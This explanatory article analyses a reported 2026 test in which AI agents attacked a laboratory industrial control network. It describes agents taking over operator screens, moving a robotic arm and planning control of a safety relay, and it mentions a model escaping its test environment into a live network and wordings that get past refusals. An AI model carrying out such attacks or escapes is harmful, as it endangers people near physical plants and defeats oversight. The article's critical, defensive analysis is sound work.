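# Booz Allen's October 2026 test of AI agents on industrial control systems

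## Industrial control systems and the October 2026 test

On 6 October 2026 the American consulting and technology company Booz Allen Hamilton published the results of a laboratory test in which AI models attacked industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in factories, power stations and waterworks. The company set the models eight objectives in an isolated laboratory that stood in for a manufacturing plant, and they met all eight. In one run a model went from breaching the network's outer boundary to acting among the plant's controllers in just over 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In another, a model found a robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. A person had to approve each use of a software weakness and each physical action in advance. Booz Allen called the findings preliminary,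 according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026).

Engineers call such systems operational technology (OT), meaning the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. The name distinguishes them from information technology (IT), the office computers and servers that handle data. Security specialists give OT much less attention than IT, as Mark Peters, head of the American research organisation MITRE, complained in an interview quoted in MITRE's *Protecting the Systems Behind Our Everyday* (2026).

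### From the operator's screen to the motor

An operator in a control room can start the motor that drives a conveyor belt by clicking a button on a screen, usually beside a simple drawing of the belt. The screen is the operator interface, or HMI ("human-machine interface"), which shows the state of the process and accepts commands. The click changes a value in the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system rather than closing a switch on the motor. SCADA is the software through which operators monitor and control a plant. It collects and stores readings from equipment all over the site, raises alarms, and sends commands to that equipment.

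The start request then travels over the plant's network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and switches machinery according to a stored program. A PLC runs its program in a loop, often many times a second, reading every input, working through the logic and setting every output. The operator's click is one input, but the program may also require that the guard over the belt is shut, that nobody has pressed the emergency stop, and that a selector switch beside the motor is set to "remote". (An electrician about to work on the motor sets that switch to "local" so that nobody can start it from the control room.) If any condition fails, the motor does not start. Plants often build the most important conditions into the wiring as well, so that changing the program cannot remove them.

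If all the conditions hold, the PLC sends a run command and a target speed to the motor drive. The drive is a cabinet of power electronics that supplies current to the motor and sets its speed, typically by varying the current's frequency. A sensor measures the belt's actual speed, and the PLC compares that reading with the target and corrects the difference, which engineers call closed-loop control. The PLC also sends the reading to SCADA, which passes it to the HMI, where the drawing of the belt turns green.

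So the operator sees only a number that has passed through several computers, not the motor itself. Someone who can alter the SCADA software or the HMI can make the screen show a stopped belt while the real one is running. InfoCom reports that Booz Allen's study warned about an attacker manipulating a process and misrepresenting its state at the same time. A command that reaches the PLC or the drive from elsewhere on the network can also have the same effect as a click on the start button.

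Booz Allen's laboratory network had a protective relay, a device that stands somewhat apart from this chain. It measures the current and voltage on a supply line and trips a circuit breaker when it detects an electrical fault, such as a short circuit. It acts by itself within a fraction of a second, because a cable can burn before a person has read the alarm. An attacker who controlled a relay could cut the power to healthy equipment or leave it on during a fault, so engineers treat relays as critical to safety.

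### The zones between office and machinery

A well-run plant does not put all of this on one network. Since the 1990s engineers have sorted plant systems by the Purdue model, a scheme from Purdue University in Indiana that ranks systems by their distance from the physical process. Companies number the levels slightly differently. A common version looks like this:

| Level | What runs there | In the conveyor example |
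|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Office systems: email, orders, accounts | The customer's order that the line has to fill |
| 3.5 | A buffer zone of servers that pass data between office and plant | A copy of the production figures for managers |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site: scheduling, data archives, engineers' workstations | The workstation on which an engineer edits the PLC's program |
| 2 | SCADA and HMI | The start button |
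| 1 | PLCs | The program that checks the guard and the emergency stop |
| 0 | The physical process and the devices attached to it | The drive, the motor and the speed sensor |

Traffic should pass only between neighbouring levels, and only through firewalls, which block whatever their rules do not allow. Dividing a network into zones and restricting the traffic between them is called segmentation. If an office worker in a well-segmented network opens a malicious attachment, the intruder gets into level 4 but must still pass several barriers to reach the conveyor. Levels 0 to 2 make up the control zone, which holds the controllers and other equipment running the process. Booz Allen's laboratory was also divided this way, into corporate, intermediate and production zones, and had equipment from several manufacturers, according to InfoCom. The 16 minutes are the time taken to enter the control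 zone.

In many plants the barriers are weaker than the diagram suggests, because managers want live production figures and equipment makers want to service their machines remotely, and both require extra connections. Booz Allen's *Mission Recovery from a Cyber Physical System* (2023), a set of seminar slides, noted that IT and OT networks were increasingly merging and described a growing black market in access to SCADA systems. In *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack*, an article in the company's magazine, Capra, Forbes and colleagues (2026) wrote of "threats already lurking within OT systems" and argued for bringing "zero trust" to OT. Under that approach, a system checks every request, even one from behind the firewall. They wrote that the Pentagon had already put the idea into practice in its office IT.

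### How plant equipment differs from office computers

The most obvious difference is age. A company may replace its laptops every four or five years, while a PLC or a drive can run for twenty years or more. The owner bought it as part of a machine and would have to retest the whole machine after replacing it. A plant's network can therefore contain devices whose designers never expected them to receive hostile messages.

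Industrial control systems are also harder to update than office computers, which can be restarted overnight. A furnace or a water-treatment works may have no convenient time to restart, and an update that slightly changes a controller's timing can stop a production line. Booz Allen's *Build a Holistic OT Cybersecurity Strategy in 4 Steps* advises companies to test components in a laboratory to make sure that a security fix leaves the equipment working. Testing takes time, and a plant may run for months with a flaw that its engineers know about.

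Plant engineers also put safety and uptime ahead of secrecy, which makes some ordinary security measures hazardous. Locking an account after several wrong passwords makes sense for email, but in a control room it could keep an operator from stopping a machine in an emergency. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, start from the same priorities in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, their guidance on AI that plant owners install themselves. Even there, the agencies list the bypassing of safety processes as a risk and ask owners to protect the plant's availability and reliability.

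The difference that matters most for the October test is that many OT devices carry out a command without checking who sent it. Many industrial protocols (the formats devices use to exchange messages) date from a time when only people inside the plant could reach the cable. Messages in these protocols contain an address and an instruction, but no proof of the sender's identity. Newer equipment can often check the sender, but this helps only if the devices at both ends support the check and someone has switched it on. InfoCom reports that most of the agents in Booz Allen's test took advantage of this missing verification and worked through native functions, the commands and protocols that industrial devices use in normal operation. Help Net Security adds that they also used default passwords, which manufacturers set before shipping a device.

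An intruder who has reached the control zone may therefore need no undiscovered software flaw, but must know which device does what, which value starts the motor and which conditions the PLC's program requires. These details differ from plant to plant, and it takes a specialist to work them out. The scarcity of such specialists has given plants some unintended protection. Booz Allen's central claim is that AI models weaken this protection. The company estimates that they can reduce the expertise an attacker needs to get from digital access to a physical effect.

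### AI agents and harnesses

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools and reacting to the results. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act. It starts by giving the model a goal and a list of available tools, such as one that lists the devices on a network. The model writes a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next step. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness may also keep notes for it. The harness can also hold back a step until a person approves it.

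Richoux and Corbett, who study autonomy in cyberspace, describe agents as autonomous or partly autonomous systems that are driven by language models and can act without direct human oversight. Booz Allen's agents were partly autonomous. They chose their own route but had to wait for consent before the riskier steps. They used frontier models, which were among the most capable general-purpose models available at the time.

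Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from the harness. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a study of AI attackers that the company released in September, argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Models short of the frontier can still do real damage when an attacker pairs them with a harness, tools, memory and autonomy, according to the summary in ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. If that is right, the October result describes particular models in a particular harness, and someone using the same models with a better or worse harness might get different results.

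### Booz Allen's cybersecurity business

Booz Allen is based in McLean, Virginia. It had about 31,500 employees at the end of March 2026 and revenue of $11.2 billion in the year to that date. It works largely for American defence, civil and national security agencies, and also advises companies on protecting their plants. According to its *OT Cybersecurity for Business*, the company has carried out more than 500 OT security assessments, employs over 200 credentialed OT security specialists and runs three OT security laboratories. The October test took place at its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia.

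Booz Allen also sells products to defend against AI attackers. In March 2026 it presented Vellox, a suite of five tools. Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026) lists, among others, a tool that analyses malware and one that imitates an AI attacker to find gaps in a customer's defences. Only the malware analysis tool was generally available at the time. In September the company added Guile, which plants false cues in a network to lure attacking agents away from valuable systems. According to ExecutiveBiz, Booz Allen says its playbooks against AI attackers cut the agents' success by more than 95 percent in its own testing.

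Guile appeared with the company's Cyber Weapon Index, which ranks AI models by their ability to attack computer networks. Booz Allen (2026) describes the score as the average of two measures. One is how well a model finds weaknesses in compiled software without the source code. The other is how far it gets through an intrusion by itself, from first entry to full administrative control of a network. The index covered 18 models at first and 30 by 28 October, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked first, having taken full control of the test network in every attempt. The index tests models without extra scaffolding, which is slightly at odds with the company's view that a model in isolation is the wrong thing to measure. Index runs also end at administrative control of a computer network, whereas the October test continued to the industrial machinery.

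Booz Allen sells defences against AI attackers, so it gains when such attackers look fast and capable. It also chose the test's objectives and built the environment, as *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, points out. Nobody can say how broadly the results apply until an independent group has repeated the work. None of this makes the findings wrong, and the same line of business is why Booz Allen has a laboratory of real controllers to test on.

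### "Super intelligence" in the coverage

Some accounts of the test, such as the summary of Townsend (2026) in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, describe "frontier super intelligence" finding its way through industrial systems. The phrase could mislead because superintelligence, in AI research, usually means a system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Here it refers to the same frontier models that other outlets call AI.

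The wording comes from an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, a week before Booz Allen's study appeared. The order tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites and other non-statutory documents. Its full text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, praises the abilities of current systems but gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*), which includes software that recommends films.

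The order is directed at agencies, not companies, but Booz Allen has adopted its language. The Cyber Weapon Index page uses the phrase "Super Intelligence (SI), previously referred to as Artificial Intelligence (AI)". The term's legal meaning may still change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a separate statutory definition for Congress to consider.

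## How the test was set up and what was left unpublished

### The laboratory in Chantilly

Booz Allen ran the test on a network that mixed real industrial equipment (OT) with ordinary office machines (IT). Help Net Security reports that it had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. The core of the plant was two process cells, which are groups of machines that each carry out one part of production. A single SCADA gateway, a server that passes data and commands between the SCADA software and the machines, had open connections to 14 OT devices across the two cells, including every PLC the agent had identified. Most of the hundreds of devices were therefore probably computers, servers, network equipment and sensors.

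Some of them may have existed only in software. Booz Allen's services page, *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations*, describes a platform that joins simulated and physical devices in one test network, but the press accounts do not mention whether the October test used it. Simulation would matter little for the office zone, since many companies run their real servers as virtual machines, but more for controllers, because a simulated controller behaves only in the ways its programmer thought of.

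### The eight objectives

The press accounts contain no complete list of the objectives, and they differ on what the number eight counts. Help Net Security writes of eight objectives, while Townsend and InfoCom write of eight scenarios in which the agents met every objective. Six tasks are fairly clear from the descriptions:

- mapping the network
- matching the equipment to publicly known weaknesses
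- writing working exploits (code that takes advantage of a weakness)
- getting from the edge of the network into the systems that run production
- taking over the operators' screens through the SCADA platform
- finding the robotic arm, gaining administrative control of it and moving it, which was the last test

In one test, an agent also studied a protective relay. At other times, agents tried to send a stop command to a controller and to start a motor. These actions may have been part of the remaining objectives, or the agents may have taken them while pursuing something else.

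It is also unclear what counted as success. This is easy to judge for the robotic arm, which either moves or doesn't. A network map is harder to judge, since an agent could find 95 percent of the devices and miss the one that matters. In the relay test, according to Help Net Security, the agent worked out a route that could have given it control under the right conditions, but there is no report that it took control. Eurasia Review makes a similar point about the SCADA test, where the agent reported that it could make the operators' screens show false measurements. The agent inferred this ability, and no real operator was fooled. "All eight objectives met" may therefore cover some things that the agents did and others that they only showed to be possible.

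A perfect score also doesn't show the limits of the agents' ability. If Booz Allen had added harder objectives, such as keeping a process in a dangerous state while the safety equipment worked against the agent, the score might have been eight out of ten or eight out of twenty.

### What the agents knew at the start

The operators gave the agents the subnet boundaries (the ranges of network addresses in which to look for devices) but withheld source code, engineering documents and OT guidance. According to Help Net Security, the agents received only the subnet boundaries. InfoCom says they also got general directions, and describes the withheld guidance as "advanced" guidance on OT and IT.

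InfoCom's version is more plausible, because an agent needs at least a goal before it can begin. But InfoCom's phrase "general directions" could describe an instruction to find the robotic arm and move it, which would reveal only that the plant has an arm, or a page of advice on how to approach an unfamiliar plant, which would reveal far more.

The agents also started with some knowledge of industrial equipment, because frontier models are trained on a great deal of public material about it, including manufacturers' manuals, default passwords and databases of known weaknesses. They lacked knowledge of this particular plant, such as which device does what and which value moves which machine. They may have learned some of this during the test. An agent that kept its notes from one scenario to the next would already have known something about the plant by the time it went looking for the arm,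 but the press accounts don't mention whether Booz Allen wiped the notes.

It is also unclear whether the agents had to break into the network themselves. Help Net Security describes a model "breaching the perimeter", which suggests that it did. Townsend and Eurasia Review write of progress from a perimeter compromise, which would also fit an agent that started with a foothold already in place. Starting access can make a large difference. When Booz Allen tested 18 models on an office network for its Cyber Weapon Index in September, four gained full control of the network, but only one did so without a stolen employee login.

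### Human approval and the claim of autonomy

The models very probably needed a person's approval before every exploit and every physical effect, as InfoCom and the text of Eurasia Review's article report. Help Net Security and the summary at the top of the Eurasia Review article mention approval only for physical effects, which is compatible with the wider rule and may be a shortened version of it. InfoCom adds that the models had to flag risks to safety-critical equipment.

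The wider rule still leaves it unclear what counts as an exploit, because the agents got far with default passwords and native functions. Logging in with a password printed in the manufacturer's manual is not an exploit in the usual sense, and neither is sending a controller an ordinary command. If such steps didn't count, an agent could have gone deep into the plant before it needed approval, but if they did, it would have had to stop every few steps.

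Booz Allen had good reasons for the rule. A robotic arm can break itself or injure someone, and the company's September study describes a July 2026 incident in which an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network.

How much the approval rule weakens the claim of autonomy depends on what the approvers did. If they only said yes, they added nothing to the attack, because the agent had already found the device, worked out how to control it and chosen the next step. In that case, the test would understate the danger, since a criminal using the same agent would leave out the approval step and not have to wait for anyone.

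But a person who reviews each important step can also help the agent unintentionally. If the reviewer rejects a command that would have crashed a controller or set off an alarm, the agent can continue after a mistake that would have ended a real attack. The agent also learns from the refusal that something was wrong with its plan. Having to explain itself before acting may make the agent plan more carefully. By InfoCom's account, there was some human guidance, though it was limited.

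The failures in the test favour the first reading. On one run, a local setting blocked an agent's attempt to start a motor remotely. Starting a motor has a physical effect, so a person must have approved the attempt, and an approver who was steering the agent could have mentioned the setting. The same reasoning applies to a stop command that one controller at first rejected. In the SCADA test, an agent edited the wrong version of the operator interface, and nobody seems to have prevented it. These are only three episodes out of an unknown number, but in all three the people let the agents fail. The agents probably found their own way through the network, but a person made every decision to act on the machinery.

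A log of the approvals would settle most of this. It would show how often the agents asked for approval, how often they were refused, what else the approver told them, and whether the 16 minutes one agent took to reach the control zone include time spent waiting for answers.

### The harness and the Cyber Weapon Index

The press accounts do not describe the harness. This may be the most important gap, and the best evidence for that comes from Booz Allen.

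For the September edition of the Cyber Weapon Index, the company set nine American and nine Chinese models to attack a defended office network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* explains that each model had its own attacking computer and issued commands one at a time, without a harness. The intrusion half of the score had seven stages, from looking around to full administrative control. Booz Allen repeated the runs and took the scores from the network's own logs, so a model got no credit for merely claiming success. Some of the results:

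| Rank | Model | Finding weaknesses | Carrying out an intrusion | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 (xAI) | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 27 | 13 |
| 18 | Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | 0 | 9 | 4 |

Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet, which was near the bottom of the table, an attack harness and reports that Sonnet "rivaled" Claude Mythos, the top model. Only the software around Sonnet had changed. The company also found that most models stalled just short of full control when working alone, and that fairly simple supporting software closed the gap for the less capable models it tried.

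"Rivaled" is vague, though, and Booz Allen gives no score to support it. The word appears in a passage about sustaining an intrusion, so it may refer only to that half of the index. If the harness raised Sonnet's intrusion score from 27 to Mythos's 86 but did not improve its ability to find weaknesses, its average would be 43, which would rank fourth but fall far below 80. That might still be enough to attack a plant, since the October agents relied mostly on default passwords and native functions.

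This finding could make the October result either more or less worrying. If a good harness can make up for a weak model, then cheaper models, including ones that anyone can download, might also have cleared the eight objectives, and the danger is wider than a test of two frontier models suggests. But much of the skill may lie in the harness. If some of Booz Allen's OT specialists wrote tools for the agents that could already communicate with industrial devices, then the agents did receive OT guidance, in the form of software. The statement that the operators gave no guidance would still be true of the written instructions. An attacker without such specialists could not expect the same results.

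Booz Allen has its own attack software, Striker, the imitation AI attacker in its Vellox suite. In March, the company's Andrew Turner said of the AI-powered adversary that Booz Allen had "built it, to defeat it", according to Help Net Security. The press accounts do not connect Striker with the October test.

Booz Allen has since reissued the September study with an addendum that covers newer models and replaces some of the rankings. It left the original text unchanged, including the passage on the harness, so Sonnet's fifteenth place comes from the original ranking of 18 models. In the October update, Booz Allen says three models have "autonomous frontier capability", up from one in September, and four of the top ten are new to the ranking.

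### Models, runs and safeguards

Booz Allen used two advanced models from leading providers and declined to name them, according to InfoCom, citing The Register. Booz Allen's own report may contain details that journalists left out. The decision not to name the models is a little odd, because a month earlier the company had ranked 18 named models by how well they attack networks. Index scores in that ranking ran from 4 to 80, so readers could learn a good deal from the names about how rare the necessary ability is. Booz Allen also has a partnership with OpenAI that gives its engineers insight into OpenAI's plans. Nothing published suggests that the test used OpenAI's models, but the partnership gives Booz Allen an extra reason to say whose models it used.

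The number of runs is missing too, which makes a score of eight out of eight hard to interpret. It could come from a very reliable agent or from a rather unreliable one given many attempts. Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of meeting any given objective on one attempt. With one attempt at each of the eight, its chance of meeting them all is 0.3⁸, or less than one in ten thousand. With ten attempts at each, its chance of succeeding at least once on a given objective is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent, and its chance of meeting all eight is about 80 percent.

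Even if the agent attempted each objective only once, its true success rate would be very uncertain. If the objectives were equally difficult, an agent with a true success rate of 69 percent would still score eight out of eight about one time in twenty. Help Net Security's phrase "in one run" implies that there were other runs. The 16-minute run may have been the fastest, and the press accounts give no average time.

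According to the October update of the index, every American frontier provider that Booz Allen tested now restricts autonomous attacks, either by training its models to refuse, by screening what users do, or by reserving the ability for approved customers. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack when Booz Allen had no privileged account. If the two models in the factory test came from American providers, Booz Allen probably needed special permission or found a wording that got past the safeguards. Refusals can vary even between one provider's models. In the September study, OpenAI's general model refused a task that called for stealth, but a related model tuned for cybersecurity carried it out.

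A criminal without approved access might therefore get less out of the same two models. That protection may not last, because people can run GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model in the October index, on their own computers, where no provider can screen its use. It scored 70 for carrying out an intrusion, against 86 for the best American model. The best Chinese score in September was 47.

### Defenders, human attackers and cost

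The test included firewalls, segmentation and security software on individual machines, which slowed the agents or flagged unusual activity. The accounts don't mention any human defenders reading those alerts and trying to remove the agents. Help Net Security's remark that 16 minutes leaves a human defender almost no time to intervene is a reasonable inference from the timing, but nobody reports having tested it. If an alert in the third minute had led an engineer to disconnect the office network from the plant, the run might have ended.

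There is no sign that Booz Allen ran a human comparison either. Help Net Security writes that one run brought together work that used to take several specialists and days. That may well be right, but it is an estimate of how long such work usually takes. Specialists attacking the same network with the same starting information might have needed two days or two hours. Default passwords and controllers that don't check who is sending a command make the job easier for people too. Booz Allen has the staff to run this comparison, and it may be the easiest gap to fill.

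According to ExecutiveBiz, Booz Allen argues that the cost, time and expertise needed for advanced attacks are collapsing, but the accounts of the test don't include what it cost to use the two models. That figure would have helped test the claim about cost, since almost anyone can afford a $50 attack, while a $50,000 attack is mainly within reach of states and well-funded gangs.

### The company's interest and the value of its hardware

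The test followed a run of product launches. Edwards (2026), in *Booz Allen Adds Vellox Ranger to AI Cyber Defense Suite*, reported in July that Vellox Ranger, which detects intruders, had gone on general sale. The decoy product Guile and the index followed in September, and the factory test in October. The company also runs monitoring centres for industrial networks and sends out teams after a breach. Its sales argument since March has been that attackers now move at machine speed and defenders need AI to keep up, and the 16-minute figure fits that argument well.

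Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the policy it supports. In September it called for enforceable deadlines for critical infrastructure operators to show they are ready for AI attackers. Many of those operators would need to hire someone to assess them, and Booz Allen sells such assessments.

A commercial interest is more likely to influence a team's choices than to lead it to invent results. It could affect which objectives the team sets, how many default passwords it leaves in place, how many attempts it allows, and which run it puts in the headline. An honest team could make all of these choices in good faith and still produce a test that makes the attacker look more capable than it is. The Chantilly laboratory exists partly to demonstrate attacks to customers, which requires a network that can be broken into.

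Booz Allen reported where the agents got stuck and called its findings preliminary. Most of the advice that InfoCom relays, such as removing default passwords and separating networks more strictly, doesn't require a Booz Allen product. The default passwords in the laboratory may be realistic. Booz Allen has assessed enough plants to know what it usually finds, and it could publish how the laboratory compares.

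The best reason to take the test seriously is that it used real equipment. The refused stop command and the motor's local setting both came from how industrial equipment behaves, and a simulation would have included them only if its programmer had thought to. Observers can also see whether a real arm has moved, whatever the agent claims. Outsiders can seldom run such experiments on working plants, where, as Booz Allen notes, engineers strictly control every change. Few organisations have a comparable laboratory, so much of the evidence on this question will probably keep coming from companies that sell the remedy, which makes it more important for them to publish their methods.

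Booz Allen's commercial interest is a weak reason to doubt that the events happened, and the arm almost certainly moved. That interest is a stronger reason to doubt that the events were typical. The published facts don't show how often an agent would manage the same in a plant that Booz Allen had not set up.

### What a replication would have to publish

Another laboratory could repeat the test without printing anything that helps an attacker. It would not have to release commands, exploits or the details of any flaw, which it could pass privately to the manufacturers and to government agencies. It would have to publish at least the following:

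- The names and versions of the models, the dates of the runs, and whether the laboratory had access that ordinary customers lack.
- A general description of the harness, including whether any tool had industrial knowledge built in and whether the agents kept notes between scenarios.
- The instructions given to the agents, along with the test for success on each objective, both fixed before the first run.
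- Every run, including the failures, with the typical time as well as the best.
- The approval log, with refusals, comments and waiting times.
- The state of the network: how many devices were physical, how many still had default passwords, how recent their updates were, and whether anyone was defending it.
- The cost of each run, and the results of a human team that attacked the same network from the same starting point.

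Two changes to the design would add more than extra runs of the same kind. The first is to test a strong and a weak model, each with the full harness and with a bare one that only passes commands along. Comparing the four combinations would show how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the harness. The second is to have a script approve all the purely digital steps, so that a person is needed only for the steps that move machinery. The team could do this in an isolated laboratory where it can restore every computer from a backup. If the agents did equally well with the script, the human approvals had not been helping them.

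## How the agents mapped an undocumented network and recovered from failures

The agents had no drawings of the plant in Chantilly, which Townsend called "unfamiliar" to them, but their training data had probably covered the makes and types of equipment in it. Booz Allen says its OT laboratories replicate real-world equipment and software to test products and demonstrate attacks, so they will mostly buy what the company's customers own.

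The manual for a motor drive explains how the drive receives a target speed, but not which of six identical drives turns the conveyor or what else stops when the conveyor does. To learn that, an outsider needs the plant's own drawings or an engineer who has worked there for many years.

*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) listed the distinct structures of industrial systems and their proprietary protocols among the things that made them hard to attack. Frontier models have already learned a good deal about the common protocols, so the agents in the October test mainly had to work out the structure. Their success suggests that agents can handle new arrangements of well-documented parts. Many plants fit that description because they tend to buy from the same few manufacturers. The test provides little evidence about how agents would handle a 1980s controller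 whose only manual is a paper copy kept at the plant. Booz Allen could test this by adding a device with no public documentation to the network.

Knowing the equipment is also not enough. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the CritBench benchmark, five models knew the industrial field but had trouble acting in OT environments that changed as they worked. One was GPT-5.1, which is much older than the best models of October 2026. The agents in Chantilly clearly got further, but it is hard to tell whether this was due to newer models or a better harness.

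### Mapping the network and the protective relay

The agents began with ranges of network addresses. To build a useful map, an agent has to find out which addresses have devices, what kind of device each one is, and what it does in the plant. What a device does is the hardest to work out, because two PLCs of the same model look alike on the network until someone notices which machines each one exchanges data with.

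One agent noticed a protective relay that kept sending the same request and never got an answer, according to Help Net Security. It flagged the relay as safety-critical. The test's rules required this for such equipment, but the agent still had to recognise what the device was and why it mattered. It then inferred from the missing reply that someone might be able to listen in on the relay and, under the right conditions, take control of it.

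No journalist reports that the agent tried the route, that a person checked whether it would work, or what the right conditions were. Untested plans from language models deserve some suspicion. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes a study in which the security company Frenos had models plan attacks on water and power systems from information the company supplied. The best models usually produced workable plans, but some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the model did not have. An agent on a live network can discover such errors by trying the plan. The relay agent apparently stopped before trying its plan, which was sensible given what a relay does.

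The opening may also exist partly because the test took place in a laboratory. In a working plant, a relay usually has the equipment it is configured to communicate with, but someone building a testbed may install the relay without the rest. Real plants also accumulate outdated configurations, though, such as devices that still try to contact a server removed years ago. The particular opening probably deserves less attention than the agent's ability to pick one repetitive message out of the traffic of hundreds of devices and connect it to the plant's safety. A tired analyst could easily have dismissed that message as noise.

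### The wrong version of the operator interface

In the SCADA test, an agent altered the operator interface but saw no change on the displays. It worked out that it had edited a version the control room was not using, found the one in use, and reworked its change. Its own full-screen image then replaced the operators' display. InfoCom and Help Net Security agree on the main points, and both report that the agent actually took over the display, not just that it thought it could.

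The mistake is easy for a newcomer to make because SCADA software, like a website, often keeps a draft that engineers edit and a published copy that operators see. Editing the wrong copy produces no error message, since the edit itself succeeds. To recover, the agent had to doubt a step that appeared to have worked. Earlier AI agents often failed to do this, and either repeated the same action or reported success.

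This failure was still fairly easy to recover from, because an agent could quickly see whether the screen had changed. Many mistakes in a plant take longer to appear. If an agent changes the wrong temperature setting on a large tank, the reading may take an hour to move, and by then the agent may have made twenty other changes that could explain it.

It is also unclear how the agent knew that the displays had not changed. It could have checked for itself if the system let remote users open the same screens as the control room, as many SCADA systems do. If someone in the laboratory told it, it had help that a real attacker might not get.

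### The SCADA gateway and the "lie"

The same agent found that the SCADA gateway already had trusted connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the agent had identified. Control engineers would expect this of a gateway, but the agent had no drawings to work from. It also concluded that an attacker who controlled the gateway would not have to break into the devices one by one, because they would accept the gateway's messages as part of normal operation.

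"Every PLC it had identified" may not include every PLC in the plant. Booz Allen knows what it installed and could easily compare the agent's map with its own inventory, but no such comparison appears in the press coverage.

The agent inferred from the gateway's connections that it could send real commands to the controllers and at the same time "make the operator screens lie". It did replace the picture on the control room's SCADA screens, but nobody reports that it fed operators false readings while changing the process behind them.

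Replacing everything on an operator's screen is very different from deceiving the operator convincingly. An operator whose whole screen suddenly changes knows at once that something is wrong and can press the emergency stop. To be convincing, false readings have to drift as real ones do, agree with each other and with the alarms, and remain believable even if a colleague standing next to the machine calls the operator.

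SimSpace's *OT one-premises security testing* describes how Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, changed their speeds while operators saw only normal readings. Its makers had prepared it for that one type of plant. The October test did not show whether an agent could do the same in a plant it had only just mapped.

### Why recovery matters more than any single step

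An intrusion into a plant is a long chain of steps, and small differences in the ability to recover add up along it. Suppose that an attack takes ten steps and that the attacker has an 80 percent chance of getting each one right at the first try. A script that stops at the first failure will complete all ten about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). The figures change quickly for an agent that notices some of its failures and repairs them:

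| Share of failures repaired | Chance of getting past each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 11% |
| Half | 90% | 35% |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 82% |

The agent in the bottom row handles failures better than the script but is no better at any individual step. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the operator-interface episode is more informative than a list of what the agents broke into.

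Programmers can write fallbacks into a script only for problems they foresee. The malware that cut power to part of Kyiv in December 2016 included a component for disabling protective relays, but analysts later found that this component had failed because it sent its messages to the wrong addresses. The malware could not detect the error, and its developers were not there to correct it. An agent that checked the result and looked for the cause, as the one in the SCADA test did, might have found the mistake.

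Until recently, attackers needed human specialists for this work. A protection engineer would recognise the relay, a SCADA developer would suspect a second version of the interface existed, and a network specialist would understand the gateway's connections. Few people can do all three jobs, so a team that hit an unexpected problem might have to find another expert and explain the plant to them. Such delays would help explain Help Net Security's estimate that the work used to take days.

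The calculation in the table assumes that the only consequence of a failure is that the attacker has to try again. That is roughly true in a laboratory where nobody is trying to remove the agent. In a working plant, a failed attempt can raise an alarm or stop a machine, and an engineer may notice unexplained edits to the draft of the operator interface. An agent that needs five attempts may still finish quickly, but the plant's staff have five chances to notice it.

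Recovery also depends on reliable feedback. In *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries*, an article on Booz Allen's website, Sant-Miller reports that when the company planted false cues in a test network, the attacking agents followed false paths, rechecked their assumptions and wasted effort. Techniques that disrupted the model's reasoning affected more than two-thirds of the attackers' decisions. These are Booz Allen's own figures for Guile, which it sells, but the mechanism is plausible. Rechecking allowed the agent to recover in the SCADA test, where the screens were accurate, but it can use up an agent's time in a network full of decoys.

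### How often recovery failed

No published figure shows how often the agents in Chantilly failed to recover. The closest is Help Net Security's statement that they "often" switched methods or found another route. InfoCom says that in some cases they looked for another method or route, which doesn't mean they found one. One controller rejected a stop command "at first", so the agent presumably got it through later. There is no report of whether the agent that could not start a motor remotely ever found another way to do it.

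The episodes involving the relay, the operator interface and the gateway are also the ones somebody thought worth telling. There may have been several runs in which an agent pursued a dead end for hours and gave up, but those would be less interesting to report.

Unlike Booz Allen, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published the number of attempts in its own, different test. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave OpenAI models a single objective in Zero Energy, a simulated, well-defended office network with no planted route for attackers. News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent could still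 score 12 out of 12, but that score is far more informative than one reported without the number of attempts.

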